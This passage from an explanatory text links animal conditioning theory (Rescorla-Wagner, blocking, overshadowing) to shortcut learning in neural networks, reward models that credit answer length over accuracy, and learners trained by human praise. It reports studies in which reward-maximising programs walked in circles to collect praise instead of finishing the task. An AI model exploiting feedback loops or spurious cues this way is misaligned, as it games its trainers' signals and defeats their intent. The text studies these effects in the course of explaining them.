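which is zero for the rats with a 40% chance of shock at all times and 0.1 for the rats that received shocks only in a tenth of the tones. (This assumes the same β with and without shock. If the two differ, the values shift, but equal probabilities still leave the tone with nothing.) An animal can therefore become sensitive to contingency without keeping any tally of probabilities.

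Rescorla first proposed that animals track the two probabilities directly. A textbook chapter, *Representation-Level & Behavioral-Level Theories of Classical Conditioning*, gives several reasons why he abandoned that account by 1972. For example, animals sometimes learn from a single trial, when they can't yet have two probabilities to compare.

Also in 1968, Wagner and three colleagues kept one cue's reliability constant and varied the reliability of the cues presented with it. A light always appeared with one of two tones. For some animals, the outcome always followed the light with the first tone and never followed it with the second. For others, it followed half the time with either tone. The outcome followed the light on half the trials in both groups, but the animals whose tones predicted the outcome perfectly responded less to the light. *Effect of Relative Stimulus Validity* reports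 the same result in rats, measured by how much the cue interrupted their licking.

The rule explains this result with Rescorla and Wagner's original learning rates, which are higher on trials with the outcome, but not with one learning rate for all trials. With a single rate and three equally salient cues, the strengths settle at 0.67 for the first tone, −0.33 for the second and 0.33 for the light if the tones are informative. (A negative strength lowers the expectation that other cues create.) If the tones are uninformative, each tone settles around 0.17 and the light still settles around 0.33, so the light's strength does not explain the difference in the animals' behaviour. With the original rates, the light settles around 0.44 if the tones are uninformative and at 0.33 if they are informative. Hoppe and colleagues' proposal to drop the extra parameters would make the rule simpler but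 lose this prediction.

### When the spurious cue comes first

Competition between cues protects a learner when the true cue is the first one it learns or the most noticeable. If a learner already expects approval for correct answers, and correct answers later happen to be long, it will give no credit to length because the approval leaves no prediction error to learn from.

By the same arithmetic, a learner that credited length first can fail to credit correctness. If length already has a strength of 1 and every later approved answer is both long and correct, the learner fully expects each approval, so correctness stays at 0 however many correct answers the person approves. Salience can also mislead the learner. Length is much easier to detect than correctness, and if their saliences are 3 to 1, length gets three quarters of the credit even when both start at 0.

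More answers that are both long and correct will not help, because they fit every way of dividing the credit between length and correctness. Two other kinds of trial do help. In one, the spurious cue appears without reward, as when the person rejects a long wrong answer. Under the rule, length must then have a strength of 0. In the other, the true cue appears alone with reward, as when the person approves a short correct answer, so correctness must have a strength of 1. Mixing either kind with long correct answers eventually moves all the credit to correctness.

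Correction takes many trials. Suppose length starts with a strength of 1 and correctness with 0, αβ is 0.2 for both, and corrective trials alternate with long correct answers. If the corrective trials are rejected long wrong answers, after eight rounds length has fallen to 0.40 and correctness has risen to 0.45. If they are approved short correct answers, the figures are 0.55 and 0.60. Short correct answers can't lower the strength of length on their own, because the strength of an absent cue does not change. Length loses strength when the next long correct answer appears and the two cues together predict more approval than the person gives.

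Kamin tried the first of these remedies on rats. He alternated trials of noise and light together, which ended in shock, with trials of noise alone, which did not, for 16 trials in all. Rats with no earlier training learned the difference well, with a ratio of 0.13 to the light. Rats that had already received 16 trials of noise followed by shock did not learn the difference. They continued to fear the noise with or without the light, and the light had no effect on them in the final test. Kamin observed that they behaved as if the noise now brought a shock only some of the time. By the calculation above, the light should have reached a strength of about 0.4, so an established error was harder to correct in these rats than the rule predicts.

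The order of the trials also mattered. In rats given four trials of noise with shock, Kamin could prevent blocking by playing the noise 12 times without shock before he introduced the light. If he did this after the trials with both cues, the rats showed no fear of the light. The rule predicts both results, because rats can learn about the light only if there is a prediction error when the shock follows both cues. It is therefore better for a trainer who can choose the order to show that a spurious cue does not predict the outcome before the true cue starts to appear with it.

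### Surprise or attention

A rat that has heard a tone many times without consequence is later slow to learn that the tone signals a shock. Psychologists call this latent inhibition, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule in its basic form does not predict it. During the first exposures there is no shock and the rat expects none, so λ and ΣV are both zero and the tone's associative strength should not change. Wagner and Rescorla allowed in 1972 that the salience of a cue might decline with exposure, but they did not work out when or by how much.

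*A Model for Pavlovian Learning* (Pearce and Hall, 1980) reviews two further problems, both from blocking experiments. In one experiment, rats learned that a cue came before two shocks eight seconds apart. The experimenters then added a new cue and left out the second shock, and the rats learned to fear the new cue. The rule predicts no gain in fear, because an outcome weaker than expected can't produce a positive error.

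The second problem is that rats may learn about the added cue on the first trial on which the two cues appear together, although under the rule a fully expected shock should produce no learning. The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh found that rats learned as much about the added cue on that trial as rats with no earlier training did, and that blocking began only afterwards. Similarly, Kamin had found that blocked rats retrained with the light alone learned faster than rats that had never seen it, but no faster than rats that had seen it on just one trial with the noise. Other experimenters have obtained blocking with a single trial, though, so this objection is less secure than the one about the missing shock.

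Mackintosh's theory gives each cue its own error, λ − V, instead of a shared one. Cues compete through attention, which replaces the fixed salience α. Attention to a cue rises if it predicts the outcome better than the other cues present and falls if it predicts worse. A rat therefore learns normally about an added light on the first trial, finds that it predicts the outcome less well than the noise, and attends to it less from the next trial on. In 1977 Mackintosh and two colleagues tested this by giving rats a surprising second shock on the first trial with both cues. The extra shock did not affect learning on that trial but increased it on the next, as expected if surprise affects what the animal attends to later.

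Pearce and Hall agree with Mackintosh that attention changes from trial to trial, but in their model a cue loses attention when the animal can accurately predict what follows it, since there is nothing more to learn. They point to an experiment in which a tone first signalled a weak shock and then a stronger one. Rats with this history learned about the stronger shock more slowly than rats for which the tone was new, even though the tone had always been a reliable signal. This result is hard to explain with Mackintosh's theory, under which attention to the tone should have remained high.

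If blocking comes from lost attention, a blocked cue should be harder to learn about later. Allen, Padilla and Gluck (2002), in *Blocking in Rabbit Eyeblink Conditioning Is Not Due to Learned Inattention*, tested this with rabbits, which learn to blink at a signal that comes just before a puff of air to the eye. Six rabbits had 700 trials with a tone and then 500 with tone and light, which blocked the light. They then had 500 trials with the light alone. They learned at the same rate as six rabbits that had never seen the light, which supports the shared-error explanation over learned inattention. But Allen and colleagues excluded one blocked rabbit that never learned about the light, because it may have had a sensory defect. The other blocked rabbits blinked at the light more often than the rabbits new to it, so they had learned something about it in the earlier trials, and that head start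 could have hidden some loss of attention.

Physiological evidence also supports error correction. As a rabbit learns to blink in time for the air puff, the puff produces less activity in the inferior olive, the part of the brainstem that relays the puff signal to the cerebellum. An inhibitory pathway runs back from the cerebellum to the olive, and Allen and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which a drug that interfered with this pathway disrupted blocking. The pathway seems to subtract what the animal already expects from the signal that drives learning, as λ − ΣV does. This is good evidence for one reflex in one species, but other kinds of learning may well involve both error correction and attention.

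The American psychologist Ralph Miller proposed the comparator hypothesis, which holds that cues compete when the animal is tested, not when it is trained. The animal learns about every cue that comes before the shock, but responds to a cue only if its link with the shock is strong enough compared with those of the other cues. On this view, a blocked rat has learned that the light precedes a shock but does not act on it because the noise is a better predictor. Reducing its fear of the noise should then reveal its fear of the light. Kamin's rats showed no such recovery, while later experimenters have reported both outcomes. If Miller is right, discrediting the spurious cue may be enough to correct a misattribution, but if the Rescorla-Wagner rule is right, the learner also needs new rewarded trials with the true cue.

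### Fifteen failures to replicate

Kamin's work drew on more than 1,000 rats, and he called blocking robust and easy to reproduce. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reports 15 experiments with mice and rats, none of which produced a blocking effect that held up. These were all the animal studies of blocking that the team's senior member, Tom Beckers, had run or supervised since 2004, except for two early failures whose details were lost.

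Maes and colleagues used stricter control groups than Kamin's main one. His had no first phase, whereas theirs received the same number of shocks or rewards after a different cue. Most of the procedures closely followed published experiments, and the fifteenth experiment was an exact replication with a large sample. In the first four experiments, most of which used 20 to 24 mice, no comparison came close to statistical significance. Maes and colleagues suspect that journals have mostly published the successes. They do not deny that blocking exists, but argue that psychologists do not know which conditions it requires.

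Fabian Soto disagrees in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, pointing out that ten of the experiments combined two cues from the same sense, such as two sounds. Kamin had used a noise and a light, which are easy to tell apart. The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats cues that appear together as separate items whose strengths add up. In several newer theories, an animal can perceive similar cues as a single whole, in which case what it learned about one sound carries over only partly to the combination. The combination then predicts the outcome less well than it would if the strengths added up, so there is less blocking.

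In three of the remaining five experiments, the control animals hardly responded to the added cue, so the blocked animals had no room to respond less. In the other two, both in mice, a light should have blocked a tone. Soto suggests that the tone was more noticeable than the light. He also cites *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* (Sanderson, Jones and Austen, 2016), in which a visual cue blocked a sound in mice only if training continued well after the mice had stopped improving.

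Soto acknowledges that he proposed his explanation of the two mouse experiments after their results were known. He and others had published simulations of the prediction about similar cues before the failures appeared. But he knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction directly, and some researchers have obtained blocking with two cues from the same sense. Maes and colleagues defended their view in a reply, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*.

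The dispute damages blocking's reputation as a dependable effect more than it damages the idea of a shared error. Soto notes that Rescorla's contingency results and Kamin's unblocking also support that idea. If he is right about the ten experiments, though, the sums in this section apply only where the learner treats the cues as separate, because an animal that hears two tones as one sound has no second cue for the first to block.

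## The same competition in neural networks and reward models

Overshadowing also happens in networks that learn to recognise pictures. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph, then trained a standard deep network to tell the animals apart. The network classified every altered picture correctly, including those it had not seen in training. On unaltered pictures its accuracy was 43.2%, which is worse than guessing if cats and dogs are equally common. The altered pictures still showed the animals' whiskers and outlines, but the network had learned only brightness.

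Such networks usually train on the same penalty (loss) as a reward model, −log P, where P is now the probability of the correct label. Each weight changes in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss, so an example on which P is already close to 1 produces almost no change. Once brightness brought P close to 1 on every picture, the network could learn little about whiskers from them. Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation, after the gradient, the set of slopes that determines how each weight changes.

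They also proved a bound for a small network trained on very simple data. Suppose every example of a class has one feature, a tenth of them also have a second, and neither feature occurs outside the class, so either one is enough to identify it. But if training stops once the network is 99.99% confident about every example in the class, its confidence about an example with only the rarer feature is at most 72%. If the rarer feature occurs in one example in a hundred, the limit is 52%, barely above chance.

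### The theorem and the remedy

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the observation into a general theorem. They describe each feature by its strength in the training data, s, and by how strongly the trained network responds to it, z. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger leaves the network responding less to feature 2:

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Under the theorem, this happens whenever the two features overlap in the same examples and feature 1 is stronger. The proof covers two classes, two slightly overlapping features, and networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights. It concerns the end of training and, as *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out, does not explicitly show the gradients shrinking along the way.

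Training usually includes a small penalty on large weights. Pezeshki and colleagues replace it with a penalty on the square of the network's output, a method they call spectral decoupling. The network can then no longer reduce its loss by becoming ever more confident based on one feature, so it still makes errors that help it learn the others. They compared the two methods on images unlike most of those in the training data.

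| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour usually pointed to the wrong answer | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour of blond men, 0.85% of the training faces | 40.35% | 83.24% |
| Small objects (CIFAR-10) with slight, deliberately misleading changes | 30.1% | 67.7% |

In the digit test, colour had agreed with the label 80 to 90% of the time in training but agreed only 10% of the time afterwards. A quarter of the labels were wrong on purpose, so no method could exceed 75% accuracy. The improved network had still learned colour. Given coloured squares with no digit, it did as badly as the ordinary network, but it was less sure of its answers, so a digit's shape could outweigh its colour when both were present. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the problem to a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves, where learning the arrows is harmless unless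 the learner stops there and never learns chess.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. For the digits, the researchers tuned its settings on the test pictures, as they did for the rival methods. For the faces, they used a variant with four settings to tune. Average accuracy on the faces also fell, from 94.61% to 91.64%.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found a limit to the remedy. They analysed linear networks trained on data in which a shortcut fits most examples, as when 95% of cats and 5% of dogs are dark. Such a network learns the shortcut first and still relies on it heavily after training converges, provided the examples within each group vary. As the output penalty grows, the balance between features approaches that of a network trained to minimise squared error, which also favours the shortcut.

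The Rescorla-Wagner rule reduces squared error. In the example of the hundred answers, the rule eventually gave length no credit, but the learner in that example could detect correctness perfectly. If the learner detects correctness only roughly, length provides extra information about which answers are correct, and the rule permanently gives it some of the credit.

### What decides which feature wins

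A single spurious cue can influence a network more than several genuine cues combined. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, trained small networks on a task where the right answer was the majority vote of 17 genuine cues. They added one stronger cue that matched the answer about 90% of the time in training and half the time in testing. Test accuracy was between 62% and 67%, depending on the optimiser (the procedure that converts gradients into weight changes). When the added cue contradicted the right answer, accuracy was 25% to 38%. Networks trained without the added cue reached about 80%, so the genuine cues were learnable.

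The Muon optimiser did worst on this task, but it resisted the spurious cue best on another task, where the cue matched the answer about 65% of the time. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) attributes a similar reversal to how salient the cue is, using handwritten digits with one telltale pixel. Ordinary gradient descent concentrates on the dominant feature, while Muon learns both features at the same time. Muon therefore does worse than gradient descent when the pixel is faint and better when it is bright.

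More data can lead a network to abandon a simple shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression. A complex rule takes more information to describe, so it is worth learning only if it prevents enough errors over the whole data set. The theory predicts that networks switch from simple shortcuts to complex features as data accumulate, and the paper's partly synthetic experiments support this. This switch requires the shortcut to fail sometimes, because otherwise the complex rule prevents no errors. If the complex cue is the unreliable one, a smaller data set can keep the network from learning it.

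Zhang and Liu also report that, on a task with thousands of irrelevant inputs, networks' accuracy on the hardest examples was about 50%, no better than chance. Blanking out the irrelevant inputs after training made no difference, but blanking them out from the start raised accuracy to between 73% and 83%, which suggests that the timing of an intervention matters. This is not blocking, because the irrelevant inputs were noise and did not predict the answer. The networks may also have contained useful information that their final layer failed to use.

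### The shared error in a reward model

Training a reward model amounts to what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls "logistic regression on reward differences". Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features:

r = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length

For each pair, let d₁ and d₂ be the preferred answer's accuracy and length minus those of the rejected answer. The score difference is then Δr = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. Write σ(Δr) for the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the person's actual choice. The slope of the penalty, −log σ(Δr), with respect to Δr is −(1 − σ(Δr)), and Δr itself rises by dᵢ for each unit added to wᵢ. Multiplying the two gives the change in each weight after one pair, with learning rate η:

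Δwᵢ = η (1 − σ(Δr)) dᵢ

The bracketed term is the same for every feature. It corresponds to λ − ΣV in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with 1 as the outcome and σ(Δr) as the expectation, and dᵢ takes the place of salience. This error is 0.5 when the two answers score equally, close to 1 when the model scores the rejected answer much higher, and close to 0 when it scores the preferred answer much higher. Pairs the model already predicts well therefore contribute little, which makes blocking possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this effect as implicit "hard-example mining".

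### Accuracy and length in three data sets

Suppose first that every preferred answer is more accurate by 1 and longer by 3, in the model's units. Both weights start at zero, so the first error is 0.5. With η = 0.1, the first pair adds 0.05 to the weight on accuracy and 0.15 to the weight on length. The second error is 0.38, which adds another 0.038 and 0.113. Every update keeps the weights in the ratio 1 to 3. Each weight multiplies its own difference, so the contributions to the score are in the ratio 1 to 9. When the score difference reaches 3, accuracy contributes 0.3 and length 2.7.

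This is overshadowing. Comparing the weights alone understates the effect, because a larger difference both speeds up learning and increases what each unit of weight contributes to the score. In Rescorla-Wagner terms, the cues have saliences of 1 and 9. The model predicts held-out pairs of the same sort with 95% confidence. But if the more accurate answer is shorter by 3, the score difference is 0.3 − 2.7 = −2.4, and the model gives a 92% probability that the person prefers the less accurate answer. The result also depends on the units. If the model measured length in units three times as large, both differences would be 1 and the features would share the credit equally.

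To illustrate blocking, suppose the model has already learned from pairs that differed only in length, so that a length difference of 3 now gives a score difference of 3. It then trains on pairs in which the preferred answer is longer by 3 and more accurate by 1. The first error is 1 − σ(3) = 0.047 instead of 0.5, so the weight on accuracy initially grows about ten times more slowly. With η = 0.1, that weight takes about 35 pairs to reach 0.1, compared with three for a model that starts from zero.

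In the third data set, the more accurate answer is longer by 3 in half of the pairs and shorter by 3 in the other half. If the weight on length is zero, both kinds of pair produce the same error, so their effects on that weight cancel when averaged and it stays at zero. Both kinds increase the weight on accuracy.

Balanced pairs can also undo blocking. The model that already gives a score difference of 3 for length and has no weight on accuracy has an error of 0.047 when the better answer is longer and 0.953 when it is shorter. The larger errors on the second kind of pair push the weight on length down. The two errors average 0.5, so accuracy gains weight as fast as it would in an untrained model.

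A partial imbalance has milder effects. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) shows that a simple logistic learner starts to put weight on a shortcut whenever the shortcut's average correlation with the label is positive, even if the true signal predicts the label perfectly. The shortcut need not become the dominant feature. If the better answer is longer in nine pairs out of ten, the weight on length rises to about 0.6 and then falls towards 0.37, while the weight on accuracy keeps growing. Stopping training early would therefore give length too much influence.

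Developers can change the balance without collecting new answers by giving some pairs more weight in training. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) does this for a reward model that had learned surface cues that predicted the preferred answers in its data. The method estimates how increasing each pair's weight would change the model's errors on a set of test cases, works backwards from these estimates to a weight for every pair, and retrains the model.

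In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a reward model that adds up scores for ten safety rules. They argue from the Bradley-Terry gradient that a rule with almost evenly spread ratings gains almost no weight, because such ratings resemble random guesses. This is the balanced case again, although evenly spread ratings would still gain weight if they followed people's preferences.

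### Where the parallel stops

The Rescorla-Wagner error can reach zero, whereas 1 − σ(Δr) only approaches it. If people always prefer the same kind of answer, the weights never stop growing, and blocking only delays learning about accuracy. But training ends after a limited number of pairs, so a delay can matter just as much as preventing that learning entirely.

The two rules behave more alike when human choices are inconsistent. If people choose the longer, more accurate answer in only 90% of pairs, the average change in each weight is proportional to 0.9 − σ(Δr), which is zero when the score difference Δr is about 2.2. If length alone already produces that difference, the weight on accuracy does not grow on average, and blocking is complete.

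In DeltaNet language models, certain layers keep a running memory of the text and correct it by the delta rule. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows that this update matches the Rescorla-Wagner rule term for term. When two cues are equally salient and do not overlap, the fraction of learning the second cue loses to blocking equals the strength the first had already reached, however many joint trials follow. Qiao also found blocking in trained DeltaNet models, but not in models with standard softmax attention. These results concern what a model temporarily stores while reading, not how training on preferences changes its weights.

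The worked examples also treat accuracy and length as ready-made inputs. As Lambert describes, developers often turn a language model into a reward model by adding a small layer that computes the score from the network's last internal state. If they trained only that layer, the derivation would hold exactly, with the numbers in that state as the features. If training also changes the layers below, the features change too. Every weight's update still includes the factor 1 − σ(Δr), but the rest of the update depends on how changing that weight would affect the two scores, and that effect varies during training. A fixed salience can't represent this changing effect, so blocking and overshadowing are only analogies for the network as a whole.

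Some features are also much harder to construct than others. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of mathematics, where a reward model would have to check the working to judge whether a solution is correct. The model has difficulty learning to do this and relies instead on how detailed the solution is.

Pretraining, the earlier training on bulk text, partly determines which features are easy to use. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models. One developer had trained a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to "Freedom".

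Christian and colleagues then trained two reward models of their own, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical settings and about 77,000 preference pairs. The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based model did, and words about relationships lower. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stopped changing about a third of the way through training. In further tests, the Llama-based and Gemma-based models took roughly 100,000 pairs to become similar, and models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

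Blocking would produce a lasting head start like this, because preference pairs that a model already predicts well do little to change it. But the experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that the pairs contained too little evidence about love and freedom to change either model's ranking.

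## People training a virtual dog and a robot with praise and scolding

A reward model scores an answer the same way however good the learner's other answers are, but people may praise a beginner for something they would criticise in an expert. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people do this by asking online participants to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones.

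The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest route around them. After every step, participants gave feedback with a slider that ran from punishment (scolding or a mild electric shock) to reward (praise or treats). The researchers recorded this feedback as a number from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing.

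The dog's behaviour was scripted, so the feedback didn't change it. The dog behaved in its usual way for two rounds and took the alright route in the third. Everyone therefore rated the same first step in the third round, but people had seen different behaviour in the first two.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
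| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

On average, people praised the step only if they had seen the dog do worse, so their approval depended on the dog's recent behaviour as well as on the step itself. The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. Tiredness could explain that decline, but it would not explain a change from praise to scolding.

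### Why praise fades

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that human feedback resembles what engineers call the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Q is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes that action and then follows its current policy. V is what it can expect if it follows its current policy from the start, so V is the average of Q over the possible actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one.

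Suppose the bad, alright and good routes are worth 0, 6 and 10 points. If one dog always takes the bad route, its V is 0 and the alright route has an advantage of 6. If another dog always takes the good route, its V is 10 and the alright route has an advantage of −4. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage will praise the first dog for taking the alright route and scold the second for taking it.

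The formula also explains why praise fades. If a dog takes the good route with probability p and the bad route otherwise, V is 10p and the advantage of the good route is 10(1 − p). The advantage falls from 9 when the dog takes the good route 10% of the time to 5 at 50% and 0 at 100%.

The advantage is a kind of prediction error, but here the trainer has already subtracted what the learner usually achieves. A learner that treats the feedback as a fixed reward will therefore misinterpret the fading praise.

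The formula doesn't fit the experiment perfectly. When an alright dog repeats the alright route, it does no better or worse than usual, so the advantage is zero, but people gave that step −18.3. They may have been comparing the dog partly with the best route, or expecting it to improve by the third round.

### Dogs that would walk in circles

A learner that treats praise as a reward to maximise can run into a different problem. Ho, Littman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), using a virtual dog in a garden of nine tiles. The dog had to get from the lower left corner to a house in the upper right by going up the left side and along the top. The four tiles at the lower right were flowerbeds. Thirty-nine people watched 24 different dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from a shock (−1) to treats (1).

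On average, people rewarded steps along the path and punished steps into the flowerbeds. But a dog could walk most of the way to the house, cut back through the flowerbeds to the start and collect the praise again. The six steps of this loop earned an average total of +1.20. Entering the house ended the round, so the dog could earn no more praise. A loop that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain is called a positive reward cycle.

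*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) extended the work and found that 36 of the 39 people had created at least one loop of this kind. Sixteen people tended to praise any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could have earned praise indefinitely by pacing back and forth. The wording of the scale made little difference. Loops appeared for 36 of 40 people who could give only physical rewards and punishments, such as rubs and shocks, and for 35 of 40 who could only praise or scold.

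People might remove these loops once a dog had learned the task. In a version with a single dog that improved from day to day, the six-step loop still earned +0.67 after two perfect days. In a longer version, after seven perfect days, it earned +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. But people still gave the correct steps before the last one about 0.43 on average, whereas the advantage formula predicts no praise for them by that point.

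Ho and colleagues then let people train programs that actually learned from their feedback. Some programs maximised total reward, while others treated each response as evidence about whether the step was correct. The 180 participants in the first study knew that their bonus depended on the dog's performance. Both kinds of program learned to stay on the path, but people reliably taught only the second kind to enter the house. The reward maximisers went in circles to collect praise, and people didn't praise them any less. Two further studies found a similar pattern, including one that showed pictures of preschool children instead of dogs.

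The reward maximisers could be taught. A simulated teacher succeeded with every program by rewarding only entering the house and punishing stepping into the flowerbeds or walking backwards. Human trainers could have done the same.

The researchers conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate which acts are correct. Their experiments show that people's feedback suits a learner that interprets it this way, but they are weaker evidence about what people intend, because someone who didn't understand why the dog was circling would also have left the loop in place.

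Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, show that if a trainer gives 1 for every correct act and 0 for every wrong one, the behaviour that earns the highest total reward is exactly what the trainer wants. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the proof assumes that the rewards never stop, whereas in the garden a dog that enters the house gets no more praise.

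Treating feedback as information also helps explain why its effects can last after the feedback stops. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) give the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing them after the mentor has stopped reading the work, whereas a learner that wrote them only for the praise would eventually stop.

### A robot that forgot what it had learned

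*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, by Knox and Stone, describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method that learns to predict how much praise each action will receive and takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER avoids the loops by ignoring future praise. It treats feedback as a fixed label for an action in a given situation.

In the version that Shah and colleagues analyse, the prediction is a weighted sum of features, and each weight changes by

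Δwᵢ = α × (feedback − predicted feedback) × xᵢ

where α is the learning rate and xᵢ is how much the action changes feature i. This is the delta rule. Blocking and overshadowing therefore follow mathematically for this version of TAMER, with changes in features as the cues.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback that reflects the advantage. For a policy with two actions, COACH is the policy gradient method from the pigeon section with the trainer's feedback in place of the reward. It needs no separate baseline because the trainer has, in effect, already subtracted one. If the feedback follows the advantage, COACH gradually reaches a policy that no small change would improve. Shah and colleagues show that the original COACH can settle on a worse policy when the feedback is a fixed reward or label, because it doesn't discount later rewards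 as the task requires.

To compare the methods, MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, it chose to move forward or backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. The trainer used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. With COACH, the robot learned each of five behaviours in less than two minutes: following a pink ball, hiding from it, approaching it from a distance but backing away up close, going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and going only to the cylinder.

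TAMER learned only the three behaviours that involved the ball alone, and it tended to forget earlier lessons as it learned new ones. The researchers built a simple case to show why. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and they taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

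The delta rule explains this odd result. Suppose the robot predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for moving. If it stays and receives a single reward of 1, the error is −4. If the update closes 60% of that gap, the prediction for staying falls to 2.6, which is below the prediction for moving, so moving becomes the better choice. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely, so a trainer can praise less over time without weakening the behavior.

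The robot study is a demonstration, not a controlled comparison. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the fading praise that COACH was built to handle. COACH could also credit a much longer stretch of past behaviour than TAMER could. This mattered for teaching the robot to go to the cylinder, because the trainer led it there with the ball and then gave one large reward for the whole journey.

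The trainer used the ball as a lure and later took it away, and the robot still went to the cylinder. The robot learned with a variant of COACH that changes the action scores directly, without the factor that shrinks an update when the policy already favours the action. Any feature the robot detects can then gain credit, however strongly another feature already favours the action. Under a shared prediction error, the ball should have blocked learning about the cylinder because it already controlled the robot's movements. The variant may have helped the lure to work, but it also lets a spurious feature gain credit alongside the true one. The trainer then has to remove the spurious feature's credit with negative feedback.

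### Praise that arrives late

People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. In that time the TurtleBot makes 6 to 24 more decisions, so a learner that credits its latest action will often credit the wrong one. COACH therefore applies feedback to the decision made six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. TAMER, as the researchers ran it, divided the credit evenly among the decisions made 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the feedback.

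COACH also uses an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent decisions:

trace ← λ × trace + contribution of the decision six steps ago

When feedback arrives, the policy changes by the learning rate times the feedback times the trace. (Here λ sets how fast the trace fades and is unrelated to the λ of conditioning.) The researchers set λ to 0.95 for feedback of +1 or −1, so a decision made 0.6 seconds before the one that gets full credit gets 40% as much. For the large reward of +4, they set λ to 0.9999, so a decision made a minute earlier gets 83%.

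An eligibility trace credits praise to the earlier decision that earned it, but also to everything else the learner did around that time. An unnecessary movement will therefore persist if it always accompanies the right one.

The best settings vary between tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues trained a version of COACH with a deep network to act in Minecraft from images alone. Their learner made a decision about once a second, so they shifted the feedback by a single step. The learner mastered its tasks in 10 to 15 minutes of interaction.

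Some feedback refers to behaviour that hasn't happened yet. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) notes, in reviewing earlier experiments, that people use praise to encourage a learner or to comment on what they expect it to do next. Shifting this praise back in time moves it further from the behaviour it refers to. In one of those experiments, adding a separate button for encouragement made people less likely to use the feedback button for it, and the learner performed better.

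### What silence means

Suppose a trainer praises a robot for stopping at a ball that happens to lie on a red rug, and the ball and the rug each acquire a strength of 0.5 as cues. The robot later stops at the rug when the ball is elsewhere, and the trainer gives no feedback. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule with αβ = 0.2, ten such stops reduce the rug's strength from 0.5 to about 0.05.

TAMER and COACH would learn nothing from those ten stops, so the robot would continue to stop at the rug until someone scolded it. The version of TAMER that Shah and colleagues describe skips its update when the feedback is zero, and COACH multiplies its update by zero. Arumugam and colleagues' version of COACH stores only stretches of behaviour that end in feedback, up to a maximum length, so a long silence never enters the training data.

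Treating every silence as missing praise would correct the error about the rug but cause a new one about the ball, because the trainer will probably no longer praise the robot for stopping there once it does so reliably. Silence can mean that the act was wrong, or that it was right and the trainer has stopped praising it. The learner needs to know something about the trainer to tell which.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, address part of this problem with SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning). They assume that a trainer misjudges an act with probability ε. The trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ after an act that seems correct and μ₋ after one that seems wrong. The probability of silence is then

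(1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ if the act was correct, and

εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ if it was wrong.

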